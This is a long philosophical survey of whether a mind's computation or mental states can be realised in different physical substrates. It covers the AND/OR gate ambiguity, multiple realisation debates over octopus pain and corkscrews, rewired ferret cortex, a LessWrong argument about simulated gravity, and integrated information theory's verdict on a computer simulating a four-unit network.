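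In *Computation without Representation*, Piccinini (2008) identifies computational states by their functions in a mechanism, which he thinks we can describe without mentioning content. According to Shagrir, Piccinini accepts that a device's surroundings help determine what it computes, but thinks we need to consider only the immediate surroundings. The keyboard and display may be enough for a computer, and the sense receptors and muscle fibres for a brain. If the three-level gate controls a robot arm, and only a high output moves the arm, the gate computes AND.

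Shagrir replies that the ambiguity can spread to the arm. Suppose a high output moves it a long way and a medium output moves it a little. If a small movement counts as movement, the gate computes OR, and if it doesn't, the gate computes AND. We could look beyond the arm and notice that only the large movement reaches an apple, but the small movement might reach a smaller apple. Shagrir allows that some description of functions might settle every case, but thinks nobody has provided one. His own account avoids the difficulty partly by assuming we know what the voltages represent.

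Dimitri Coelho Mollo, who also thinks of computation in terms of mechanisms, identifies the computation with the gate's functional profile, a table of how its three levels interact, with neutral labels such as A, B and C in place of the voltages. On his view, the gate performs a single computation with three kinds of input, and AND and OR are two ways people can use it.

### The price of relying on physical structure

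Dewhurst also denies that being AND or OR is part of a gate's computation, but identifies the computation with the physical pattern itself. Sprevak's gate could serve as an AND gate if we chose the right meanings for its voltages, and so could a gate that outputs 0 volts only when both inputs are 0 volts. But the two gates respond differently when one input is 0 volts and the other is 5, so we could easily tell them apart if both were in the same machine. For Dewhurst, this is enough to distinguish their computations.

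Dewhurst's approach removes the ambiguity, because a gate has only one pattern of voltages. But two devices rarely have exactly the same pattern. Dewhurst accepts that a three-level adder and a two-level adder perform different computations, even when people use both to add the same numbers. A gate that works with 0 and 3 volts also has a different pattern from one that works with 0 and 5. Dewhurst says that, taken to its extreme, the argument might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent.

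Dewhurst starts with one mechanism that seems to compute two functions, and avoids the ambiguity by tying its computation to its physical structure. On this view, a transistor copy of a relay adding machine wouldn't perform the same computation as the original, and neither would a silicon copy of a brain. This resembles the conclusion of the VHS and Betamax argument, though Dewhurst argues for it differently.

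But Dewhurst distinguishes computations from algorithms. He suggests that the two adders run the same algorithm although their computations differ. So his view allows a brain and a computer to share an algorithm. A computational functionalist could accept his definition of computation and say that minds depend on algorithms. The functionalist would then face the original problem again, because the same voltages can fit more than one algorithm.

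Dewhurst considers two ways to deal with the loss of equivalence. One is to let experts decide which physical properties matter, so that voltage might count and temperature might not. Shagrir objects that this doesn't help if a system's only computational property is its complete physical pattern, because there is then nothing for the experts to choose from. Dewhurst's other option is to accept that no two systems perform the same computation.

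Fresco and Miłkowski (2019), in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, reject that choice. Shagrir describes their solution as a functional one, similar to Coelho Mollo's. On this view, a device's computation depends on which differences it responds to and how it responds, not on the particular voltages. A gate that works with 0 and 5 volts can then perform the same computation as one that works with 0 and 3, or one that uses high and low water pressure. We can treat gates made of different materials as equivalent without first deciding whether they compute AND or OR.

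This is a good answer to the problem of different voltages, but Shagrir notes that Fresco and Miłkowski deal only with simpler cases such as Sprevak's gate. Three-level devices are harder because a functional profile with three levels can't match one with two, even if both devices do the same job. Coelho Mollo accepts this result because the three-level device can do more. Shagrir thinks it conflicts with how scientists explain things. They would explain a machine's ability to add by citing its AND gate and XOR gate, and the explanation would be just as good if someone discovered that the gates also distinguished a third level.

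The accounts give these verdicts:

| What identifies the computation | Does Sprevak's gate compute AND or OR? | Can gates with different voltages match? | Can three-level and two-level adders match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (Shagrir, Sprevak) | It depends on what the voltages represent | Yes | Yes |
| Function in its surroundings (Piccinini) | It depends on what the gate is connected to | Yes | Yes |
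| Functional profile (Coelho Mollo) | Neither, as far as computation is concerned | Yes | No |
| Physical structure (Dewhurst) | Neither, as far as computation is concerned | No, unless experts can set the difference aside | No |

The last column matters for brains. If neurons respond to many slightly different levels of input, no two people's brains are likely to match under an account that counts every level. A standard for algorithms that counts every physical detail has the same problem.

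### Whether consciousness can depend on a choice

Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, argues that this kind of ambiguity is especially serious for computational theories of consciousness. To identify the algorithm that a physical system runs, Percy claims, someone has to make three choices that physics leaves open:

- **Where the system ends.** Suppose a laptop displays a sum, and a robot reads the screen and speaks the answer. A blind user might treat the laptop and the robot as one system, although the laptop also runs an algorithm of its own.
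- **Which inputs and outputs count.** Someone who looks at only one output of an adder has an AND gate or an XOR gate. Likewise, the numbers on a clock face divide 12 hours into 12 equal parts, but the moments when the hands overlap divide them into 11.
- **What the states mean.** The digits 1, 0 and 0 could mean a hundred or, in binary, four. Percy puts Shagrir's gates in this group.

A laptop's user can make these choices, but a theory of consciousness can't rely on a user, because a user's conscious point of view is what the theory is supposed to explain. If one observer's consciousness depended on another observer's choices, the explanation would never end, and I could change whether you were conscious by thinking about your brain differently.

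Percy argues that computational theories are attractive partly because they imply that consciousness has effects, that it can occur in any suitable material, and that it occurs in some physical systems but not in nearly all of them. Percy examines several theories and concludes that the arbitrary choices give defenders of each theory reason to weaken at least one of these claims.

Computationalists can answer the problem about meaning by saying that consciousness depends on causal structure, not on what the states represent. Percy accepts this answer, except for theories that make representation essential to consciousness. But Shagrir's three-level gate may pose a problem for it. If the causal structure includes all three levels, then two systems that differ only in levels they never use also differ in the structure that is supposed to matter. Otherwise, computationalists have to say which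 levels they are leaving out.

They can answer the problem about inputs and outputs by accepting every choice at once. Mallah compares a physical system to an object that is both round and made of rubber. One observer may mention its shape and another its material, but it has both properties whether or not anyone looks. In the same way, the adder would contain an AND gate, an XOR gate and an adder without any observer having to choose among them.

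If the right computation is enough for a mind, a device that performs two complex computations at once might have two minds. Shagrir argues that such cases undermine the claim that computation is enough. Computationalists could accept that two minds are possible in principle, but add that the second computation would probably be the wrong kind. For example, regrouping the voltages in an adder produces two OR gates, which can't add. Nobody has shown that regrouping the voltages in a simulated brain would produce a second working brain.

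Accepting every computation could also make consciousness extremely common, though Percy doesn't think this follows automatically. A billion grains of sand can form an enormous number of patterns, but each grain can only fall to the ground once, so the heap can't carry out long chains of operations. Researchers can investigate whether a river or a tree runs the right algorithm once theorists have said exactly what that algorithm is, which Percy thinks they haven't done yet. For example, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. Without a stricter definition, any part that sends its state to two other parts counts as broadcasting.

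The problem of where a system ends is harder. We know that at least one conscious system exists and that it interacts with its surroundings. If a person stands in a river, the person and the river together form a larger system that contains all the computation needed for consciousness. So do the person and the riverbank, and so on without limit. Computationalists could look for a natural physical boundary, perhaps in the shape of the brain's electromagnetic field, but consciousness would then no longer be independent of the material.

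A simpler reply is that only the part of the larger system that runs the right algorithm is conscious, so adding a river to a person doesn't create a second mind. Percy considers this possible but risky, because brains differ from one another and may contain spare parts. Someone who loses a single neuron presumably stays conscious, so the rest of the brain seems to have had everything consciousness needs even before the neuron died. Defenders of the theory have to explain why there was only one mind all along. So do people who think consciousness requires living tissue, since a brain with one neuron fewer is still living tissue.

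## Pain in humans and octopuses

Even if philosophers agreed about which computation a brain performs, they would still need a reason to think a different kind of mechanism could produce the same mental state. The best-known reason comes from other animals. An octopus has around 500 million neurons, but most are in its arms, and it has no cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. If octopuses feel pain, then pain doesn't require a brain like ours.

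### Putnam's argument

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, a paper that first appeared in 1967, argued against the identity theory, according to which pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. He had no objection in principle to statements of this kind. Physicists discovered that the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, although people can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules. Neuroscientists might make a similar discovery about pain, but Putnam thought it very unlikely, because the brain state in question would have to meet three demands:

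- Mammals, reptiles, octopuses and all other animals that feel pain must be able to be in it.
- No physically possible creature that is incapable of pain may be able to be in it.
- Any alien that feels pain must be in it too, as a matter of natural law.

If humans and octopuses are in different physical states when they feel pain, pain can't be identical to both states, since the two states would then be identical to each other. Identifying pain with the human state alone would be arbitrary.

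Putnam admitted that pain might have a single physical basis. Octopuses and mammals evolved eyes separately, from different kinds of cells, yet he described the eyes as "virtually identical" in structure. Evolution might likewise have produced the same physical basis for pain everywhere in the universe, but he called this an ambitious hypothesis. Identity theorists make the same claim about every mental state, which is more ambitious still. If even one state, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals, the general theory would fail. A defender could join the two physical states with an "or" and call the result a single physical state, but Putnam dismissed this as an ad hoc manoeuvre.

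He proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He described organisms as probabilistic automata, which are machines whose rule gives the probability of each next state and each output. For example, the rule might give an animal in state A whose skin is burning a 95% chance of moving to state B and pulling away. It doesn't specify what A and B consist of. To feel pain, an organism needs the right rule, including something like preferences, an ability to learn and sensors that signal damage. Putnam added that no part of the organism may have this kind of organisation by itself, so that a swarm of bees doesn't count as one large creature in pain. (He later gave up this version of functionalism, partly because of his own argument about rocks.)

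Putnam's positive evidence is that we recognise pain and hunger by behaviour. When two animals behave alike, we have some reason to think they share a functional organisation, and much less reason to think they share physical details. But he noted that this partly results from how we apply the words. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it tried to drink and stopped when it had drunk enough, so it is no surprise that thirsty animals have something functional in common.

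This matters more for pain than for thirst. Putnam wrote that octopuses "certainly feel pain", but gave no argument for it. Someone who doubts that similar behaviour comes with similar feelings can accept everything he said about functional organisation and still ask whether an octopus feels what we feel.

### Money and the special sciences

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to economics, psychology and other sciences that cover only part of what physics covers. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People exchange money by handing over strings of shell beads or dollar bills, or by signing cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but these events have little in common physically.

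Suppose economists discover a law that situations of kind $S_1$ bring about situations of kind $S_2$. To reduce this law to physics, in the strict sense that Fodor attacked, physicists would have to find physical kinds $P_1$ and $P_2$ such that

$$S_1 \leftrightarrow P_1, \qquad S_2 \leftrightarrow P_2, \qquad P_1 \to P_2$$

Each of these must itself be a law of nature. If $S_1$ is an exchange of money, however, the best that physicists can do is a list:

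$$S_1 \leftrightarrow A \lor B \lor C \lor \dots$$

Here $A$ is handing over beads, $B$ is handing over dollar bills, and so on for every form of money that people could ever use. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if such a list matched a genuine kind in physics.

He also denied that we can make a new law by joining old ones with "or". It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. But it isn't a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat, even though the statement is true.

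Fodor concluded that each pain can be a physical event even if pain in general isn't one physical kind. He called the claim about individual events token physicalism. He also expected psychology to apply to some machines with no neurons, because engineers could build equivalent automata from practically anything.

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, answer that Gresham's law is a poor example of a law that ignores physical details. It originally concerned gold and silver coins that had worn thin or been shaved. People spent the light coins and kept the heavy ones, so the law applied because of a physical property of the money. Fodor's defenders can reply that the law still doesn't require gold, only money whose value as a material can fall below its face value, and many materials meet that condition. So a general law can limit which materials realise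 it without requiring a particular one, and laws about minds may be similar.

### Is pain like jade?

"Jade" is a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tests a hundred pieces of jadeite and finds that they all have a certain density, that is no reason to expect nephrite to have the same density. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that pain would be like jade if Putnam were right. We could learn nothing about pain in octopuses from discoveries about pain in humans, so there could be no general science of pain. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, quotes Kim as saying that multiply realised psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds".

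Kim thought that scientists could still study human pain and octopus pain separately, and reduce each to its own mechanism. Physicists already do something similar with temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that temperature is one property of molecules in a gas, a slightly different one in a solid, and something else in a plasma, where the molecules have broken apart. Even a vacuum can have a temperature. David Lewis had made the logical point in 1969 with a lottery, which has only one winning number, though that number can be 61 one week and 03 the next without contradiction. Likewise, pain could be one state in humans and another in molluscs.

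This preserves a limited identity theory but leaves open why both states count as pain. If they count because they have the same causes and effects, the identity theorist has accepted most of functionalism.

Critics also rejected the comparison with jade. Louise Antony and Joseph Levine pointed out that objects with a mass of one gram can consist of almost anything, yet what we learn from some of them often applies to the rest. Gene Witmer gave the example of a good night's sleep, which people get in many ways but about which we can still make useful generalisations. These examples show that physical variety alone doesn't prevent a property from having laws of its own.

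In his reply, Ned Block conceded more to Kim. He distinguished features that natural selection favours, within the limits set by natural law, from features peculiar to one mechanism. Humans and octopuses might both guard a wound, because animals that do so survive more often. But a painkiller that works on humans might do nothing for an octopus, because the drug acts on the mechanism, which may differ between them. Whether an octopus's pain feels like ours depends partly on which kind of feature the feeling is, and neither Kim's argument nor the replies to it settle that.

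### How finely to sort minds and brains

In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that the case for multiple realisation relies on a double standard. Its defenders count human and octopus hunger as the same mental state, although the two animals want different foods and look for them in different ways. Yet they treat small differences between brains as differences in kind. The two animals may share both a mental state and a kind of brain state if we use broad categories for minds and brains, and may share neither if we use narrow ones.

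Bechtel and Mundale supported this by pointing to how neuroscientists work. Researchers study vision in macaques to learn about vision in humans, which would make little sense if each species used a different mechanism. Brain scans also show that similar areas are active when different people do the same task.

Bechtel and Mundale's evidence is strongest for closely related animals. Macaques and humans both have a visual cortex, but octopuses don't, so we can infer little about octopuses from the success of macaque research. Bechtel and Mundale also acknowledge that neuroscientists mapping the brain use function to decide where one area ends and another begins. So a functionalist can reply that if two brains match on such a map, it is partly because their areas do similar things.

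John Bickle looked for common ground at a much smaller scale. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecules inside their neurons to turn a short-term memory into a lasting one. This is a more direct challenge to Putnam, because sea slugs, like octopuses, are molluscs. However, much the same chain of molecules helps to regulate sugar production in the liver, which doesn't form memories. The molecules may be necessary for memory in animals, but something about the arrangement of the cells must matter too.

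Other critics question whether humans and octopuses share the same mental states. Mark Couch used the example of the eye, which Putnam had used for the opposite purpose. Octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light in different ways, so they respond to different light and at different speeds. Couch concluded that their functions are similar but not the same. If the same is true of pain, then pain in humans and octopuses is not one mental state with two physical bases.

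### Corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that many supposed examples of multiple realisation are trivial. A waiter's corkscrew can be steel or aluminium, but both metals are rigid enough to pull out a cork, and nothing else about them matters for the job. Shapiro therefore considers the two corkscrews no more different as corkscrews than a red one and a blue one.

Shapiro then posed a dilemma. If two devices share the properties that let them do their job, they aren't different realisations. If they don't, there will be very little to say about both of them. Camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects are both for seeing, and mousetraps of every design catch mice, but he called such generalisations "numbingly dull". Scientists would have no good reason to put devices with so little in common in one category.

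Carl Gillett replies that Shapiro assumes the wrong account of realisation. Shapiro compares the properties of one whole corkscrew with those of another, but Gillett thinks that defenders of multiple realisation such as Fodor meant the relation between a whole and its parts. On that account, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one can be different realisations, because the rigidity of each comes from a different arrangement of atoms. This answers Shapiro's argument, but it also makes multiple realisation very common and therefore less surprising.

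Physically different devices can probably also share laws that aren't dull. A block on a spring and a suitable electronic circuit obey the same equation, which predicts how each will respond to any pattern of pushes. Polger and Shapiro might reply that mathematics explains the shared behavior. They discuss Putnam's example of a square peg that doesn't fit through a round hole, whatever the peg and the board are made of. In their view, this is a fact of geometry that applies to rigid objects, not a law about a special kind of thing. They compare it to the fact that nobody can share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. But the spring equation is true of only some objects, and finding out which ones is ordinary physics.

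### Conditions for genuine multiple realisation

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro set out four conditions. Two things are different realisations of one kind only if:

1. One science or system of classification puts them in the same kind.
2. Another puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that make them different in the second classification are among those that make them the same in the first.
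4. The difference between them isn't just the ordinary variation that the first classification already allows within the kind.

The third condition excludes differences that are irrelevant to the job. The fourth excludes differences that affect only how well each thing does the job. This leaves cases where two things do the same job in different ways.

For example, a metallurgist would put a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one in different kinds, but the difference in metal plays no part in pulling corks, so the pair fails the third condition. A second pair consists of two waiter's corkscrews, each with a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle. If a cork needs a force of 200 newtons, a lever that multiplies the user's pull by four requires a pull of 50 newtons, while a longer one that multiplies it by five requires 40. Even if an engineer classed the levers separately, the pair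 would fail the fourth condition, because this is ordinary variation in effort among corkscrews.

The final comparison is between a waiter's corkscrew and a winged one, whose two arms turn gears that raise the screw. Both remove corks, a mechanic would call them different mechanisms, and the mechanisms are what remove the corks. If both also require the same effort, the pair meets all four conditions. *Multiple Realizability* (Endicott, 2005) defines the idea to include variation in both "mechanism and materials", but by Polger and Shapiro's conditions a change of material counts only if it changes how the job gets done.

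VHS and Betamax decks are a less clear case. A shopper in 1980 would have put both in the same kind, since both record broadcasts and play them back. A repairer would have put them in different kinds, because they need different spare parts. But an engineer who classified recorders by their principle of operation could also have put them in the same kind. Both write diagonal tracks with heads on a spinning drum, so the decks fail the second condition on that classification.

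Suppose we use the repairer's classification instead. The size of the drum affects how a deck records, but if its main effect is a slightly sharper or softer picture, the drums are like the two levers, and the difference does not meet the fourth condition. Some individual parts are better examples. The light that detects the end of a VHS tape and the oscillator that does so in a Betamax deck are two ways of doing one job, like the waiter's corkscrew and the winged one.

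The answer therefore depends on which job we mean and how finely we classify the mechanisms. As whole recorders, the VHS and Betamax decks look more like two versions of one mechanism than two different mechanisms. People who think a mind could move to a new medium then can't use the decks to show that very different mechanisms do the same thing. The example is also weaker for people who think an algorithm is tied to its mechanism, because they can't assume that these two mechanisms differ in kind.

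### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

A brain can also change how it performs a function during an animal's life. The philosopher Ronald Endicott argued in 1993 that such changes within a single brain are further evidence for multiple realisation. Experiments on ferrets provide a striking example.

Ferrets are born with immature brains, so early surgery can redirect growing nerve fibres. For *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), von Melchner, Pallas and Sur operated on one side of the brain in newborn ferrets. They cut off the signals that normally travel from the ears to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes grew into the thalamus, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. The other side of the brain developed normally.

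When the ferrets had grown up, the researchers taught them to go to one spout for a reward after a sound and to another after a light. During training, the lights appeared only where the ferrets could see them with the normal side of the brain. The researchers then showed lights where the ferrets could see them only through the rewired pathway. The ferrets went to the spout for lights. If the signals had seemed like sounds, they should have gone to the spout for sounds. They could also use the rewired pathway to tell striped patterns apart, but they couldn't make out stripes as fine as with the normal pathway.

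In a companion study from the same year, *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur examined the rewired tissue. In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to lines at a particular angle, and those tuned to similar angles form groups. The rewired auditory cortex had developed such groups too. Its neurons were about as selective as those in the visual cortex, but their arrangement by angle was less orderly. Its long-range connections were partway between those of a normal auditory cortex and a normal visual cortex.

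Supporters of multiple realisation emphasise that tissue that would normally have processed sound came to process sight. Critics answer that the tissue changed its structure as well as its function. Polger and Shapiro's second condition requires the tissue and a normal visual cortex to belong to different kinds, which isn't clearly true where the two are similar. Where the tissue differed, it may have processed sight less well, which their fourth condition excludes. Kim and Bickle had made a similar point about recovery from brain damage, which follows regular patterns and often leaves people with poorer abilities than before the damage.

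The critics have the stronger argument about vision as a whole. But the neurons were about as selective as normal ones despite the untidy map, so responding to lines at a particular angle may be a small example of two somewhat different structures performing the same function. Both structures were still ferret cortex. The experiments show that the location of a piece of cortex doesn't determine its function, but that is far from showing that a mind can exist without cortex.

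### Building a procedure and finding one

Putnam and Fodor both took encouragement from computers, which can run the same program on very different hardware. Schweizer's *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* separates two relations that this comparison can blur. The first, which he calls downward multiple realisability, is that engineers can build many devices that follow the same formal procedure, from electronic circuits to Victorian gears. The second, upward multiple realisability, is that many formal procedures can describe the same physical system, such as a gate that can be described as computing either AND or OR.

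An engineer who builds an adding machine knows which procedure it should follow, so if it gives 5 + 3 = 9, the engineer knows it has malfunctioned. Nobody has a blueprint for the brain, so when a neuron does something unexpected, it may have malfunctioned, or scientists may be wrong about the procedure. Anyone who wants to run a mind on a computer must first work out the procedure by studying a brain, and the fact that programs move easily between computers is no evidence that this can be done.

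Polger and Shapiro identify a related mistake, which is to conclude that a program could run on anything because, as a mathematical object, it has no material. An abstract description of a brain is just a description that leaves out details. We can describe water as the stuff that fills the oceans, without mentioning hydrogen or oxygen, but this doesn't mean that anything else could be water.

Schweizer goes further and, like Searle, thinks that no physical system computes anything in itself, just as no arrangement of wood is a table apart from human practices. He argues that Chalmers's requirement about states that never occurred doesn't help, because real machines meet it only in part. A pocket calculator with room for six digits can't add a million and a million, and he sees no principled way to decide how fully a machine must meet the requirement. One answer is that the calculator fully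 implements a more modest procedure, addition for numbers of up to six digits. Its memory limit is then part of the procedure, not a failure to follow it. Schweizer would add that any real device can also make errors, but a definition of implementation can allow for a small error rate.

Schweizer thinks computational descriptions of the brain can have value. A good one would have to fit what neuroscientists know about the brain's causal structure and predict new behaviour and new brain states. Such evidence could give scientists good reason to prefer one description to its rivals. But he denies that following the right procedure is enough for a mind, and thinks a system must also interact with the world in rich ways.

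### From octopuses to silicon

If scientists showed that human and octopus pain meet all four of Polger and Shapiro's conditions, then pain would not be one kind of human brain state. The lack of a cortex would no longer be enough reason to deny that something can feel pain, which would remove one objection to pain in a silicon machine.

If octopuses feel pain, as humans do, that would not show that silicon can produce pain, because humans and octopuses both have living neurons that use electrical pulses and chemical signals, and bodies that they must keep alive. Chandaria and colleagues warn against inferring substrate independence from multiple realisability. They treat theories that require a particular substrate as limits on which physical systems can realise an organisation. Such a limit could rule out all chips even if it allowed any arrangement of living neurons.

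Silicon wouldn't be ruled out either if the octopus turned out to be a bad example. Polger, who defends a version of the identity theory, suggests that creatures with the same mental states may have them because they share some physical feature. A chip might also have that feature if it were a pattern of connections, but an ordinary chip wouldn't if the feature were a particular set of molecules.

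The first condition, that the simulation and the person belong to the same mental kind, is the hardest to check for a simulated brain. With an octopus, we can at least ask why an animal so distantly related to us guards its wounds. A simulation of a human brain would guard a simulated wound whether or not it felt anything, because its programmers had copied a system that guards wounds.

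## Simulated planets and a simulated network

In *We are not living in a simulation*, a 2011 essay on the forum LessWrong, dfranke argued that a computer can predict the motion of planets perfectly without producing their gravity, so a computer that predicts a brain perfectly need not produce any experience.

### Two planets in a computer

dfranke's target was Bostrom's premise of substrate independence, according to which silicon could support mental states as neurons do. dfranke restated it as the claim that any perfect simulator of a conscious being has the same experiences as that being.

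The essay's example is a universe that contains only two large spheres, which orbit each other under Newton's law of gravity. Suppose each has the mass of Jupiter, $M$, and they circle at a distance, $d$, of one million kilometres. If $G$ is the gravitational constant, each orbit takes

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{2GM}} \approx 4.6\ \text{days}$$

Each planet pulls on the other with a force of about $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ newtons. A laptop can calculate this force, but running the calculation does not make the laptop attract nearby objects any more strongly. To produce the planets' gravity, the machine would have to contain two enormous spheres, and people would no longer call it a simulator.

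dfranke drew from this the general principle that reasoning about a physical phenomenon doesn't cause that phenomenon. dfranke considers experiences to be physical phenomena, so by this principle a computer could work out exactly what a person feels without feeling anything itself.

Searle made a similar comparison in 1980, pointing out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to soak them. dfranke acknowledges that the new argument overlaps heavily with Searle's, but complains that Searle never made clear what he meant by words such as "intelligent". dfranke limits the new argument to experience, and believes that a computer with a complete physical description of a person could correctly answer any question about what that person was experiencing.

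dfranke describes the restated premise as weaker than anything Bostrom proposed, because a perfect simulator must be able to answer questions about every synapse. In another respect it is stronger. Bostrom supposes that the computer replicates the brain's processes, whereas dfranke's simulator only has to give the right answers. The two planets show why this matters. Each turns through $360° \times t/T$ in time $t$, so a program can find where they will be in 1,000 days, after about 219 orbits, without calculating anything about the days in between. Someone could deny that a shortcut of this kind would reproduce a mind and still accept Bostrom's premise.

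The point about gravity also holds without the shortcut. There is generally no such formula for the motion of three planets, so a program has to calculate it in small steps, and the program still produces no gravity.

### Gravity, multiplication and poetry

Several people who replied to dfranke said that simulated gravity is real for simulated objects. If a programmer adds a moon, the program will move it towards the planets, and nothing in the moon's world can prevent this. Another commenter argued that each universe has gravity that acts only within it, and gave the city-building game SimCity as an example. The game's gravity doesn't affect the player's room, and turning the computer upside down doesn't make the citizens fall into the sky.

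This answer works better for gravity than for pain. Gravity acts between objects, so it makes sense to say that the simulated planets pull on the simulated moon but not on us. But if the simulated person is hurting, anyone who can stop the pain has a reason to, including people outside the simulation. If nobody is hurting, "pain within the simulation" means only that the program's description of the person includes pain. The commenters can say where a simulated pain would be, but they still need a reason to think there is one.

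Another commenter pointed out that some things are computations, such as multiplying 1,234 by 5,678. Suppose a computer simulates a clerk who does this on paper. The simulated page shows 7,006,652, the correct product. The computer has done the multiplication as well as simulated it, and we can use the answer just as we would use a real clerk's.

Another suggestion was to replace experience with a less confusing product of the mind, such as a great poem. If a computer simulates a poet and prints what the poet writes, the result is a poem. dfranke can accept this, having already accepted that a simulation can be intelligent. We can read and admire a poem without knowing whether its author felt anything.

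But dfranke's argument has a gap, as the multiplication shows. The clerk's work is a physical event, and a computer that reasons about it in enough detail produces another multiplication. So the principle that reasoning about a physical phenomenon doesn't cause it has exceptions, which seem to be medium-independent processes like sorting. dfranke has to show that experience isn't one of them, and calling it physical doesn't show this.

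The person who brought up multiplication saw the dispute in much the same way. They granted that Jupiter's pull is not just a computation, and said that people build elaborate arguments to make the brain's activity seem more like one example or the other. This person thought the brain's activity was more like multiplication, but didn't claim to have proved it.

### Why the comparisons don't settle it

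Both comparisons are persuasive partly because we can check the results. We can hang a weight next to a computer to see whether it has Jupiter's gravity, and we can check its arithmetic. We have no similar test for experience. You can't feel another person's headache by standing next to them or reading a screen, even though they have a living brain, so not feeling any pain from a computer is not evidence that there is none in it.

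One commenter replaced "computer" with "brain" throughout dfranke's argument to argue that a sceptic could equally say a brain only calculates which feelings it should have, since it is just a system of chemicals and electrical impulses. Another commenter objected that we have evidence that brains have experiences, but not that only brains do.

dfranke offers a further argument in answer to someone who suggests that a chip might have experiences of its own, different from a human's. If you were a simulation with a chip's experiences, how would you know they were the wrong ones? dfranke replies that our experiences make sense. On a scorching day, you feel hot, the feeling makes you go indoors, and you can explain why you went. With a chip's experiences you might feel purple instead, and have no idea why you had gone in.

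A commenter answered that in a simulation you would object to purple and call it "hot". This is a strong reply, because a perfect simulation reproduces everything a person says and does, including their explanations.

dfranke's argument also fits badly with the essay's array of spark plugs, which sends nothing back to the computer that fires it. dfranke says that experiences are not "pure outputs", because they affect what we do next, but anything the array felt would be a pure output.

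It is also unclear how closely a machine has to copy the brain. dfranke thinks that copying every particle would be excessive, because if experience depended on the smallest details, a 0.01-degree change in room temperature would profoundly affect our minds. So dfranke agrees with functionalists that many physical details make no difference, and needs a theory of which ones do.

### How to measure integration

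Integrated information theory (IIT) is the best-known attempt to answer this question with a calculation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that Giulio Tononi first proposed the theory in 2004, and that it identifies consciousness with a kind of information that requires physical, not just functional, integration.

The theory starts from five features that its supporters find in every experience. An experience exists for its own subject, is specific, forms a whole, has definite limits and has a structure. They then look for a physical counterpart to each. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version, in which existing physically means being able to have effects and to be affected.

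Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe the calculation. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Choose a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, and list which states can follow each of its possible states.
2. Measure how far the set's current state determines its own previous and next states.
3. Find the way of cutting the set into parts that makes the least difference to this. The amount lost is the system's integrated information, $\varphi_s$.
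4. Repeat this for other sets. The set with the highest $\varphi_s$ is called a complex, and no set that overlaps with it counts as conscious.

For example, suppose two lights each copy the other's last state. Each light determines what the other does next, so cutting the connections between them loses something. If each light instead keeps its own state, separating them loses nothing, and $\varphi_s$ is zero. It is also zero if B copies A but A ignores B, because we can cut the connection from B to A without losing anything.

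To find out how conscious a complex is, one examines the causes and effects of every group of units within it, and how they overlap:

$$\Phi = \sum \varphi_d + \sum \varphi_r$$

$\varphi_d$ measures how much a group does as a whole that its parts don't do separately, and $\varphi_r$ measures the contribution of each overlap. $\Phi$ is the amount of consciousness, and the pattern of causes and effects is supposed to explain what the experience is like.

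Albantakis (2025) notes in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that exact calculations are feasible only for very small networks, because the number of states and subsets grows exponentially with the number of units. Four two-state units have 16 possible states, but 40 units have about a trillion.

Neuroscience gives the theory some support. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but doesn't seem to be essential for consciousness, and its circuits are divided into modules with few connections between them. Clinicians can also stimulate a patient's brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is, which is one of the most accurate ways to tell whether someone is conscious. But this doesn't measure $\Phi$, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that many newer theories claim to explain the result too.

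### A network and the computer that simulates it

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a network and a computer that simulates it. The network has four units, P, Q, R and S, each on or off. The computer has 117 units.

Four registers in the computer hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S. The computer's program is a table listing which state follows each of the network's 16 states. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, uses the current state to look up the next one in the table. A buffer holds the new state until a clock loads it into the registers. Each step of the simulation takes eight updates. The registers go through the same sequence of states as the network for as long as both run.

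Marshall and colleagues report the results:

| | Network | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per step of the network | 1 | 8 |
| Is the whole system a complex? | Yes | No, $\varphi_s = 0$ |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| $\Phi$ | High for its size | No more than 6 in any complex |

According to IIT, the computer as a whole is not conscious, and none of its 24 small complexes has an experience like the network's. The result was much the same whichever state the systems were in.

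The units in the network act on one another directly, but in the computer the register for P affects the register for Q only through the multiplexer and the table. Bottlenecks like these make the system easy to divide with little loss. A clock has a similar effect, because it controls when the registers change but they don't control it.

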